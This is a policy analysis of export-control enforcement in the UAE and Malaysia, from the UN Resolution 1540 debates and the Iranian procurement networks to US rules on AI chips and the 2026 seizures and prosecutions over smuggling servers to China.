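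### The objections of April 2004

Six days before the vote, the Council let other UN members comment on the draft. The record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) shows Malaysia speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement. The movement did not dispute the draft's aim and agreed that the draft could help fill gaps in existing treaties. But it thought the Council could achieve the aim without using Chapter VII, and it wanted the text to address disarmament alongside non-proliferation. It also asked for clearer definitions of terms such as "related materials", because vague ones would make national legislation slow and difficult. It said states should eventually negotiate a treaty.

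This was a common position, so it is not direct evidence of Malaysia's own view. But it was convenient for the Malaysian government, whose police had just concluded that no Malaysian law covered centrifuge casings.

Egypt objected more bluntly that the Charter gives the Council no legislative authority. It also warned that many states would need technical and material help to comply, and that Chapter VII was a dangerous tool for problems beyond a government's control. Mexico worried about the precedent, since the Council seemed to be legislating more and more on matters already covered by treaties. Norway supported the draft but acknowledged that it made far-reaching demands on all states.

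The complaint about legislating accurately described the resolution, because states normally take on general duties of this kind by treaty. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and Malaysia had stayed out of the supplier clubs. The Non-Aligned Movement's warning about vague terms has held up better, because a government can claim to have appropriate, effective controls for a long time before anyone shows otherwise.

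### What the UN can count

By August 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had filed a first report with the 1540 Committee, which the resolution created, but filing a report did not mean that a state had passed the necessary laws. Lieggi recounts that Malaysia, in its 2004 report, admitted that it had no comprehensive system for controlling weapons-related exports and that its existing export rules rested mainly on "economic reasons". It still said it needed no assistance, and offered to consider other states' requests for help.

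A count of states with transit and brokering controls would be more useful. The Committee's annual briefing of 16 March 2026, in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2026), did not include one. It reported that 157 states had named a contact point and that the Committee took part in 26 outreach events in 2025. The Committee keeps a table of each country's measures and has begun updating these tables for a review due by December 2027, so better figures may follow.

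According to Brewer (2024), the UN's 2022 review found no significantly higher level of implementation on financing than the 2016 review did, and the Committee has given states no direction on the subject. This omission matters because the Khan network depended on moving money between countries.

The Committee has also struggled to do its work. Security Council Report (2026), which follows the Council's business, noted in March that Council members had not yet agreed on the year's committee chairs and that only six of the nine expert posts were filled. Panama, the chair in 2025, told the Council that the Committee could not fully begin work until May of that year. The UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* says that "unwarranted objections" have kept the experts away from outreach events.

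Assistance has also been slow. The Committee recently asked 11 states that had requested help before January 2022 what they still needed. Its first voluntary guide to the export control duty appeared more than 21 years after the resolution. In a later debate recorded in Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, several states said that even the reporting was hard for small countries. UNODA's *1540er* (2026), a UN newsletter, describes the same problem of uneven capacity in developing countries.

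A committee in this condition could hardly have pushed the UAE or Malaysia to pass a law. Most of the pressure came from the United States.

### Dubai closes a company, then passes a law

The UAE's first step after the Khan affair was to agree, in December 2004, to host American customs officers, who would help screen cargo bound for the United States. In May 2005 Dubai joined an American programme for detecting radioactive cargo. Neither measure would have found Tahir's boxes of aluminium parts for Libya. In 2006 the UAE also joined the Proliferation Security Initiative, a group of states that cooperate to intercept weapons-related shipments.

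Mayrow General Trading was a better test of the government's attitude. *Iranian Entities’ Illicit Military Procurement Networks* (Albright, Brannan and Scheel, 2009) describes the case, drawing on an American indictment that had not yet been tried. From January 2004, Mayrow and three associated firms in Dubai allegedly bought American electronics for Iran under false end-user declarations. Investigators had found similar components in roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. American officials reportedly learned of Mayrow in March 2005 and began pressing the UAE to stop it. The UAE resisted for two years, then shut the company in March 2007.

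The UAE closed a trading company before it passed its law on strategic goods in August 2007. The lack of that law is therefore a weaker excuse for releasing Karni's spark gaps in 2003, though closing a company and holding a parcel may require different powers.

The 2007 law covered exports and re-exports of military equipment, chemical and biological materials, and dual-use items, and set up a national commission for oversight. According to the Wisconsin Project, the committee responsible for working out how to implement the law was created only in February 2009 and first met that May, 21 months after the law.

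The authorities began making seizures without waiting for the committee. In March 2008 they reportedly disrupted the import and re-export of 240 kilograms of zirconium, a metal used in nuclear fuel. In August they impounded specialised aluminium tubes from Malaysia and Chinese titanium sheets bound for Iran. A month later they stopped a Chinese shipment of aluminium sheets usable in ballistic missiles, acting on American intelligence as the Italians had at Taranto. In July 2009 they seized North Korean arms on their way to Iran aboard the ANL Australia. Even if foreign tips prompted all these seizures, they were a considerable change from 2003.

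A 2021 federal decree-law now governs the UAE's export controls. *Navigating Export Controls* (2025), by Alaqaileh and Al-Azzeh, two lawyers in the region, describes how it works. An Executive Office under the foreign ministry issues permits and works with the customs authorities of the seven emirates, a Dubai security regulator and the central bank. The exporter must identify the end user and final destination. Each permit covers one shipment and lasts 60 days, and the office does not issue permits retroactively. The law also applies in the free zones, so a company like Aryash could not avoid it by setting up in Jebel Ali.

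Single-shipment permits let officials review each consignment separately, but they create a lot of paperwork in a port as busy as Dubai's. Officials could easily spend most of their time on honest exporters, while smugglers do not apply for permits.

Customs officers have to recognise controlled goods to catch smugglers, but customs codes give them little help. The control list sorts goods by technical specification, whereas customs codes are broader and exist mainly for charging duty. For example, a computer built to run below −45°C or above 85°C is controlled, but its customs code refers only to a kind of computer. The lawyers warn that the customs classification may therefore fail to identify some controlled goods.

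### Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act

Malaysia's parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, just before President Obama's Nuclear Security Summit in Washington. American experts and officials had supported its drafting. Lieggi describes the law as one of the "house gifts" that governments brought to the summit.

The act was broader than the UAE's law of 2007. It extended controls to strategic goods transshipped through Malaysian ports and created a basis for controlling Malaysian brokers. It also authorised a Strategic Trade Controller to run a single licensing system in place of the disjointed one that the 2004 report had described. The main features of the two countries' systems compare as follows.

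| | UAE | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Main laws | 2007, then 2021 | 2010 |
| Coverage | Exports and re-exports from 2007; the 2021 law applies in free zones | Exports, transit and transshipment, with a basis for controlling brokers |
| Permits | One shipment, valid 60 days (2021 law) | A single licensing system under the Controller |
| Penalties | Prison and fines of up to 2 million dirhams (about $545,000); doubled fines, confiscation or closure of the company for repeat violations (2021 law) | At least five years in prison, plus fines |
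| Administration | Executive Office under the foreign ministry | Strategic Trade Controller |

Malaysia's minimum prison term is longer than the sentence any of the Tinners received. But courts may not impose it often, and a high minimum can make prosecutors reluctant to charge a careless exporter.

Laws of this kind depend heavily on staff. Prime Minister Najib Razak promised at a summit that Malaysia's enforcement agencies would have the resources they needed, but that is weak evidence of how many licensing officers they later had. Diplomats in Kuala Lumpur also thought many officials would be unwilling to block a shipment without clear proof that it was for a weapon, because high-tech exports matter so much to the economy. The SCOPE case suggests that such proof is rarely available before the goods leave.

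There is also little evidence of punishment in the UAE. The Wisconsin Project's chronology, which runs to 2017, records seizures and one money exchange that lost its licence, but no conviction in a UAE court. Most of the guilty pleas it lists were entered in American courts. The chronology was compiled by an American group and relies heavily on American legal documents, so it may omit cases brought in the UAE.

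Malaysia was still extending its controls 15 years after the act. The Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025) reports two directives from that year. The first, in July, required permits for AI chips. The second, dated 12 August, covered the export, transit and transshipment of goods usable in nuclear programmes or missiles. Presumably the existing list did not cover all of these goods.

### Why Malaysia acted

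Malaysia had been under a binding duty for six years when it passed the act, so the duty alone can hardly explain the timing. Paul Winter, a political scientist from New Zealand, interviewed Malaysian officials and members of civil society to find out why it acted when it did. The law puzzled him because Malaysia had little to gain in security from export controls and could lose business if they slowed its ports. He considered international norms, inducements from other governments and a change in political leadership as possible reasons.

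Winter concluded that inducements and leadership mattered most. Foreign governments, above all the United States, offered political and economic benefits, and Malaysia's new leaders wanted them. Najib, who took office in 2009, wanted warmer relations with Washington and recognised that weak controls were a serious obstacle.

The sequence fits this account quite well. In January 2009 the United States sanctioned two Malaysians connected with SCOPE. In February the American ambassador said publicly that Malaysia needed "the political will" to give controls priority. Between August 2008 and early 2010, American courts or prosecutors also dealt with at least six cases of military technology passing through Malaysia. These actions look more like pressure than reward, although the difference may not matter much to a government that wants good relations.

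The norm may still have had some influence. American and European officials had been helping Malaysia with drafting and licensing for several years before Najib took office, and Resolution 1540 gave them an agreed standard to work towards. Without it, a Malaysian law might have covered only exports, as many older laws did. People interviewed years after a decision may also favour explanations based on personalities and deals, because they remember those better than the slow influence of a UN text. The study is also limited to one country.

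Still, the UAE's history supports the same conclusion. It closed Mayrow after two years of American pressure, and Lieggi attributes Dubai's tighter transshipment controls to pressure from the United States and other partners. A universal duty seems to have worked in these two places mainly when a powerful government insisted on it.

### Did the trade leave Dubai?

The US Government Accountability Office found that about half of the Iranian procurement cases it examined involved the UAE, and 20 per cent involved Malaysia or Singapore. The UAE was therefore the main hub, and South-East Asia was a substantial second one. But a single set of shares cannot show whether trade was moving from one to the other.

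Project Alpha, a research group at King's College London, counted 122 cases of Iranian procurement. The count includes only cases that somebody detected and made public, so a port where nobody looks for illicit shipments will appear clean, and one that starts making seizures may appear to get worse.

Lieggi reported that traffickers made noticeably more use of Malaysian ports after Dubai tightened its controls. She wrote that Iranian buyers in particular seemed to be sending goods through Malaysia to avoid making the original supplier suspicious. Mayrow is the best-documented example. The indictment alleges 18 completed or attempted purchases through the Dubai network and 13 through a Malaysian one. The Malaysian network centred on Vast Solution, a company allegedly run by an Iranian living in Malaysia.

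At first the Malaysian company worked with Mayrow. Mayrow placed three of the first four Malaysian orders, which were made between November 2006 and February 2007, but none after the UAE shut it down in March. That same month, Vast Solution ordered tilt sensors from New Jersey in its own name, declaring that they were for the University of Malaysia. Albright and colleagues thought the Malaysian network had gradually replaced the Dubai one entirely.

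The Malaysian orders began about nine months before the UAE passed its law and several months before it closed Mayrow, so the law does not explain this shift, although writers often connect the two. US sanctions on the main people and companies in 2006 may be a better explanation. A buyer whose name is on a sanctions list that American suppliers can check needs a new name, and a company in Malaysia provides one. Mayrow's closure then removed what was left of the old arrangement. The law could still have discouraged others from coming back to Dubai.

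The new route sometimes went through places with stronger laws. In September 2007 an Iranian in Britain allegedly ordered more of the same sensors, naming the University of Manchester as the end user. Another order went through a firm in Singapore, which had controlled strategic goods since 2003. A false end user in a respectable country may be more useful to a smuggler than an unguarded port, because it gets the goods past the supplier, whose licence or declaration is often the hardest step.

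Dubai also kept much of its trade after the law of 2007. In one of the Malaysian purchases, another Dubai company, Al-Faris, allegedly handled the order and the payment to the supplier in Florida. The Wisconsin Project lists at least seven shipments of vacuum pump equipment, usable in enrichment, that went to Iran through a UAE free zone between December 2007 and November 2008. Another scheme, from 2007 to 2011, aimed to move over 105,000 parts to Iran through a company in Dubai. In 2015 a UAE firm was buying equipment for making carbon fibre, and in 2017 the US Treasury named another as a front for Iran's missile programme. Nobody has a reliable figure for the total trade, so it is impossible to tell whether it was shrinking.

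### Satellite equipment at Jebel Ali, 2025

A more recent shipment followed a route similar to those Tahir used. According to NDTV's summary of a Financial Times investigation, a company in the emirate of Ras al Khaimah arranged to send nearly 1.8 tonnes of Chinese satellite equipment from Shanghai to Iran in late 2025. Six large cases held a motorised antenna 4.5 metres across and other equipment. The buyer was allegedly the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which runs missile and drone programmes.

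A Chinese ship unloaded the container at Jebel Ali. An Iranian ship, the Rama III, then took it to Bandar Abbas. This was apparently transshipment, which Resolution 1540 covers if the goods are weapons-related. The account is based on leaked shipping records and contracts, and on satellite photographs of a ship matching the Rama III in port.

How much this shows about the 2021 law depends on whether the antenna needed a UAE permit. It may not have, because satellite communication equipment has many civilian uses and the named recipient was a telecommunications company.

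An officer who checked the names, though, would have had reason for doubt even without recognising the antenna as military equipment. The recipient had links to an Iranian group that the United States had sanctioned in December 2023, and the shipping agent named in the records had been under American sanctions since the same year. The UAE has no general duty to enforce American sanctions, but a strategic goods office could reasonably treat a name on such a list as a reason to open the container.

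### Displacement and its costs

Salisbury concluded from his study of Malaysia that controls in one country tend to push a network into another. The Mayrow case largely supports him. Closing a trading company has little lasting effect if its owners can place the same orders through a colleague abroad. A workshop is harder to move, since setting one up takes time. SCOPE made its first recorded shipment about a year after it was founded. Controls in a hub should therefore disrupt manufacturing more than trading, but hubs are used more often for trading.

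However, being forced to move arguably makes the trade harder. Each new intermediary must be paid and instructed, and may make a mistake or talk. In the Malaysian purchases, an Iranian buyer had to explain by email which university to name as the end user, adding that "of course you can use any other company". American prosecutors later obtained the messages. One shipment of 12 sensors was recalled and may never have reached Iran.

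Small risks also add up over many shipments. As an illustration, if an extra stop gave officials an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing each shipment, the chance of at least one discovery in 13 shipments would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49 per cent. Thirteen is the number of alleged Malaysian purchases. One discovery can expose the whole network, as it did at Taranto.

The weak point of this calculation is the 5 per cent figure, which might be close to zero in a port with no relevant law and nobody checking. The extra stop would then add only time and freight charges. Additional companies can also make a network harder to detect. Mayrow's managers allegedly divided their Dubai orders among four firms at the same address, so that each supplier saw only part of the business. An investigator with all the papers would have found the shared address suspicious, but a supplier in Arizona or Florida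 had only its own papers.

Whether displacement helps the authorities therefore depends a good deal on where the trade goes next. Moving a network from Dubai to a country with a licensing office and some willingness to share information probably makes it easier to catch. Moving it to a country like Malaysia in 2007 may have made it harder to catch for a few years, since suppliers had learned to be wary of Dubai but had less obvious reason to worry about Malaysia.

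## AI chips pass through some of the same places, 2022 to 2026

American electronics bound for Iran passed through Malaysia and Singapore in 2007. American prosecutors allege that, from October 2022, smugglers also moved AI chips to China through both countries.

The Khan network could have centrifuge casings made from drawings at a competent machine shop, but only a few factories in the world can make a leading AI chip. A smuggler therefore has to obtain a genuine chip and divert it from its intended buyer. The chip cases have no real counterpart to SCOPE, the Malaysian company that made centrifuge parts to order. Third countries in these cases either receive chips and send them on, or host chips that customers in China use remotely.

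### American rules reach third countries in stages

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export licensing, issued its first rule on AI chips in October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send advanced computing chips, and computers containing them, to China. The requirement also covered re-exports, so anyone moving a controlled chip from Malaysia to China needed an American licence. A seller in California did not need one to send the chip to Malaysia.

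Malaysia and Singapore were thus exempt as destinations. Asher Karni had used the same kind of exemption in 2003 to get spark gaps through South Africa. At first, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur could order chips under the company's own name, like any other Malaysian customer, unless the company was on an American blacklist.

BIS closed part of this gap a year later with a second rule, also called *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It extended the licence requirement to more than 40 further countries on lists that BIS already kept for other purposes. These included the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia but not Malaysia or Singapore. The rule also covered companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever their branches were. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered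 Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement dates from 17 November 2023 and applies to the companies' subsidiaries abroad.

Dubai therefore lost its licence-free supply of chips while Kuala Lumpur and Singapore kept theirs. In one American case, the alleged shipments through Malaysia and Singapore had already begun in October 2022, a year before the lists changed. Some smugglers may have moved to South-East Asia after the change, as writers have said Iranian procurement did after the UAE's law of 2007, but none of the cases described below shows this.

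In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners would have had nearly free access, while countries under arms embargoes would have had almost none. Most other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE, would have been in the middle tier, with national quotas.

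Small orders did not count towards the quotas. A buyer in the middle tier could receive up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) a year without a licence, equivalent to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

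The allowance was presumably meant to spare universities and ordinary companies the paperwork. But it would also have appealed to a smuggler, for much the same reason that Alfred Hempel had kept his heavy water consignments just under 1,000 kilograms. Ten companies with different names but the same owner could together have ordered 17,000 chips a year, and only someone who knew who owned the companies would have recognized one large order.

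The allowance was never tested. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The rule remained in the regulations, leaving lawyers unsure which older requirements still applied, so BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences.

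In January 2026 BIS made direct sales to China somewhat easier by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the Nvidia H200 and less advanced chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the conditions. A Chinese buyer who can get an H200 with a licence has less reason to pay a smuggler for one. The change did not help buyers who wanted newer chips or those BIS would refuse.

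### The rule of 19 November 2026

The interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended the destination exemption for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS describes as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Exporting or re-exporting advanced chips to these countries, or transferring them within one, now requires a licence. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is taking comments until January 2027.

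Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without this licence, but the exporter has to file reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. A Malaysian bank therefore needs a licensed shipment for its new servers, while an American cloud company in Malaysia does not. An American address is an imperfect sign of trustworthiness, since prosecutors in two of the larger criminal cases accuse people connected with American server companies, although they are accused as sellers and the exemption is for recipients.

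Under the other main part of the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. Nvidia's newer B200s are much faster, so roughly 330 of them would reach the same total.

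An operator cannot easily avoid the threshold by spreading customers over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note for clients, explains that BIS adds together "linked" data centres that share workloads as one system. The control also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers after the chips arrive, and the owner or operator may then have to apply for a licence. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays.

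The main changes for third countries since 2022 are as follows, leaving out the January 2025 rule that BIS never enforced.

| In force from | Shipment to Malaysia or Singapore | Shipment to the UAE | Sale to a Chinese company's branch in a third country | Remote access from China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | No licence | No licence | No licence | Generally not covered |
| November 2023 | No licence | Licence | Licence | Generally not covered |
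| November 2026 | Licence, except for US-headquartered recipients | Licence | Licence | Licence above 12 million TPP |

The rule also puts pressure on governments. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export control system. The UAE and Malaysia passed their strategic goods laws under similar pressure, though Washington then applied it mostly in private.

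Singapore responded the day the rule appeared, saying that it has a strong rule of law and does not condone companies that use their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). Two days later, Singapore and the United States agreed to follow up on arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026). The agreement sounds like the start of a negotiation over how to get Singapore off the list.

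### Malaysia controls the way out

In July 2025, 16 months before the American rule, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin. The trade ministry used the catch-all section of the Strategic Trade Act because the chips were not on Malaysia's control list. "American origin" presumably includes chips that an American company designs and a Taiwanese factory makes, since the rule would otherwise cover almost no chips.

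Before then, Malaysia had something close to both kinds of exemption. A seller needed no American licence to ship chips to a Malaysian buyer, and Malaysia had no specific permit requirement for sending them on. Re-exporting them to China was illegal under American law throughout, but no licensing officer in either country had to review the sale. These conditions lasted from October 2022 to July 2025, the same period as the alleged shipments in the American case mentioned above. The match is probably partly chance, since prosecutors brought charges in August 2025 and the shipments would have stopped about then anyway.

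Malaysia still does not require a licence to import AI chips (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). A government that wants data centres has an obvious reason not to require licences for the chips they use. Approved data centre investment rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021, or 0.4 per cent of all approved investment, to RM95.8 billion, or 43.9 per cent, in the first half of 2026 alone.

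But a country that licenses only exports has trouble checking whether any chips are missing. In November 2026 the trade ministry was going through customs records to find out whether chips imported into Malaysia had been re-exported. If importers had needed a licence, the ministry could have started from a list of chips and their declared users. Instead it had ordinary customs declarations, which use broad product codes.

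American opinion of Malaysia's efforts was fairly favourable at first. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called Malaysia "a high-risk transshipment point" but credited its officials with cracking down. He wanted the United States to help them identify the real owners of the new data centre companies. A year later BIS put the country on its list of five. The listing seems a little unfair to a government that had begun to seize chips, though the seizures were also evidence that smugglers were using its airport.

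### Seventy-two servers, then thirty

On 5 June 2026, customs officers inspecting cargo at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that the servers had arrived by air in the airport's free trade zone and were bound for another Asian country. Their papers listed them as "computer components". Customs put their value at RM52.9 million, or about $13 million.

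On 15 October officers in the same free zone found another 30 servers, declared as electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) values them at RM50 million. Customs linked the shipment to a syndicate it believes was behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June. In both cases officials called in a Malaysian company that had handled the shipment.

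Officials have declined to name the country the servers came from or the one they were going to. Reports of the seizures mention China because of the American controls, and China is a reasonable guess for the destination, but Malaysian customs has not confirmed it. The chips arrived from another Asian country, so they had already passed through at least one other exit point.

Customs officials spoke of both "transit" and "re-export". The accurate word is transshipment, because the servers were unloaded from an aircraft into a free zone and were to leave on another without entering Malaysia's customs territory. The permit rule covers all three, so the choice of word should not affect the case.

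As far as officials have disclosed, these seizures came from inspections at the airport, whereas the officers at Taranto already had the container numbers. Officials may have left out a tip. Still, customs officers have a better chance of recognising servers than centrifuge casings, which even Malaysia's nuclear experts struggled to identify. A server declared as electric components looks wrong as soon as the box is open, and the model numbers of its chips can confirm what it is, but an officer first has to choose that box from everything else in the zone.

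### Charges in California and New York

The earliest of the larger American cases is against two Chinese nationals living in Pasadena and El Monte, near Los Angeles. Prosecutors charged them in August 2025 with shipping controlled Nvidia chips to China from October 2022 to July 2025 through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The Straits Times puts the value at tens of millions of dollars.

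On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. He is accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd et al., 2026), a technical paper that reviews the cases, reports that the indictment alleges a route through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user paperwork. The servers allegedly contained Nvidia's A100 and H100 data-centre chips and its RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming graphics cards.

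Rajaraman and colleagues note that investigators pieced these cases together months or years afterwards from shipping and payment records. They had plenty of records because the money and the first leg of each shipment were in the United States. Prosecutors in the Khan cases depended far more on help from other governments.

Federal prosecutors in New York made the largest allegation so far in an indictment they unsealed on 8 December 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced the indictment, which added Shuwei Shao to a case that prosecutors had opened against two other men in March. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) describes Shao as the head of an unnamed Chinese electronics company. Faisal's *US Charges Three Men Over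 Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (2026) identifies the other two men as a co-founder of an American server manufacturer and the former manager of its Taiwan office.

Faisal puts the value of the servers in the alleged scheme at about $2.5 billion, more than eight times the Earthmade figure. But Faisal's is a secondary account on a small website, and the total may include servers that never reached China.

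If the New York allegations are true, the case also differs from Khan's because senior people from the manufacturer knew what was happening, whereas SCOPE's managers said they did not know what their parts were for. End-user certificates are of little use when the people collecting them know they are false.

### Singapore prosecutes the lie to the supplier

Singapore's prosecutors took a different legal route in February 2025, charging three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would finally use the servers. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister, told reporters on 3 March that the servers had gone on to Malaysia. Prosecutors later charged a fourth executive, the finance chief of a local technology firm.

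In November, Singapore authorities charged another executive, a Chinese national, over the purchase of 917 servers. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* calls the servers "smuggled" in its headline, but the article describes "questionable purchases" of servers that "may contain" Nvidia chips, which is closer to what has been established.

Fraud is a useful charge for a hub state because the prosecutor only has to show that a buyer lied to a seller to get the goods. In Singapore, the prosecutor does not have to show that the goods were on a local control list or that the country enforces American export rules, which its government has said it is not obliged to do. Malaysia might have been able to charge Tahir with fraud in 2004 if he lied to SCOPE about the parts, although lawyers could argue about whether a company that was paid in full had suffered a loss.

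The charge requires a deceived supplier, so it would not fit a case in which the supplier took part in the plan, as the New York prosecutors allege people at the server manufacturer did. It also does nothing to stop a shipment, because the lie is usually discovered only after the goods have left.

Singapore may matter more as a place to buy than as a place to ship from. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025 attributed about 18 per cent of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore but less than 2 per cent to products shipped there. Most of this is ordinary business, since multinational companies often centralise their invoicing. But a suspicious order can also be placed in a Singapore company's name while the servers go straight from a factory in Taiwan to another country. Customs officers in Singapore would see as little of that order as officers in Dubai saw of a broker's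 sale.

### Megaspeed and three governments

Megaspeed is a cloud computing company based in Singapore, with a Malaysian arm called Speedmatrix that rents space in data centres. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that the December indictment alleges Shao was working on Megaspeed's behalf when he conspired to divert the servers. All three defendants in the indictment are individuals. Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for every restricted chip in its stock.

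A cloud company has a natural reason to buy thousands of AI chips, much as SMB Computers had one to ship boxes through Dubai. The allegation against people working for Megaspeed is that servers went to China. Keeping chips in Malaysia and renting them to Chinese customers would generally have been lawful under American rules before November 2026. Nobody could tell from a purchase order which of the two a cloud company intended, so someone would have to go to the data centre and count the chips.

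Malaysia's government seemed unsure for a week what it was investigating. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence and no foreign government had made a formal request. On 13 November his ministry said its visits to data centres were routine monitoring and had not cleared anyone. The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) reports that the home minister then disclosed a police investigation into the alleged diversion of chips, under way since April 2025. Police were examining whether smugglers were using Malaysia as a transit hub or working through local proxy companies, but the minister announced no findings.

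These statements can all be true if the police were looking at the general problem and not at this company. On 19 November a deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would conduct its own review under domestic law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). In 2025, an earlier inquiry into reports that a Chinese company in Malaysia was using Nvidia servers to develop AI found no evidence of illicit trade.

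Singapore investigated Megaspeed and other companies in 2025 but complained that it had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States. Malaysia said that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request. American officials may have had reasons to hold back, such as protecting their own criminal case, but they may also have been tolerating smuggling. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions press accounts that the Commerce Department had turned a blind eye to it.

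### How many chips?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the published estimates are rough. In June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such estimates have to start from reported deals and then allow for hidden ones, and the size of that allowance is largely a matter of judgement.

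Rajaraman and colleagues repeat an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. The figure matches one in a Financial Times investigation from that month, which drew on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. Because the investigation traced actual transactions, it is better evidence that the trade was large than of its exact size.

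The Malaysian seizures allow a crude conversion from dollars to chips. Customs valued the October servers at about $407,000 each and the June servers at about $180,000. If each server held eight chips, $1 billion would have bought between 20,000 and 45,000 chips. At the same rate, a full year's total would be between 80,000 and 180,000, which is consistent with the middle estimate for 2024.

I think that agreement is weak evidence because the years differ, customs values may be far from black-market prices, and nobody has published how many chips the seized servers held.

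The same figures give some idea of how much Malaysian customs is catching. The two seizures together were worth about $25 million, or 2.5 per cent of the $1 billion estimated for a single quarter. Customs linked the syndicate to five attempts, so there may have been other seizures. Smuggling through Malaysia may also have fallen since the permit rule began, which would make the comparison with 2025 misleading.

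### Using the chips where they are

Many Chinese companies did not need to smuggle chips, because they could rent them in a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand and use them from China. If the chips are in Johor, for example, the computation runs there and only data crosses the border.

BIS had deliberately left remote access to computing outside its export controls. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export under its regulations, and it repeated the advice in 2014 (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). This position was reasonable when the typical customer rented a little capacity for office software. It became hard to reconcile with the chip controls once a company that could not buy an H100 could rent a thousand of them. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence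 Technology* (2026) gives this as the reason for the November rule, which was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round shipment restrictions.

It is now disputed whether all the earlier renting was lawful. Morrison Foerster writes that, in the rule, BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past arrangements. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice would have a fair complaint if BIS now treated its contracts as violations.

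People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Much of that half must be ordinary computing. But if a tenth of it, 70 megawatts, runs AI chips, and each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, that would be 50,000 chips, or about 66 times the threshold in the American rule. On these assumptions, Malaysia's data centres would have given Chinese customers about as much computing power as several months of smuggling.

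The Khan network had nothing like this to sell. A customer such as Libya could in principle have paid for centrifuges in another country and left them there, but someone would still have had to carry the enriched uranium, a strictly controlled physical material, across a border. An AI chip produces a trained model or that model's answers, and the customer can receive either over the same connection.

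The table below groups the cases by role. The status column shows what officials or prosecutors had done by early December 2026. No verdict appears in the public accounts of any case.

| Case | Alleged role of the third country | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 72 servers, Kuala Lumpur airport | Transshipment | Seized June 2026; investigation |
| 30 servers, Kuala Lumpur airport | Transshipment | Seized October 2026; investigation |
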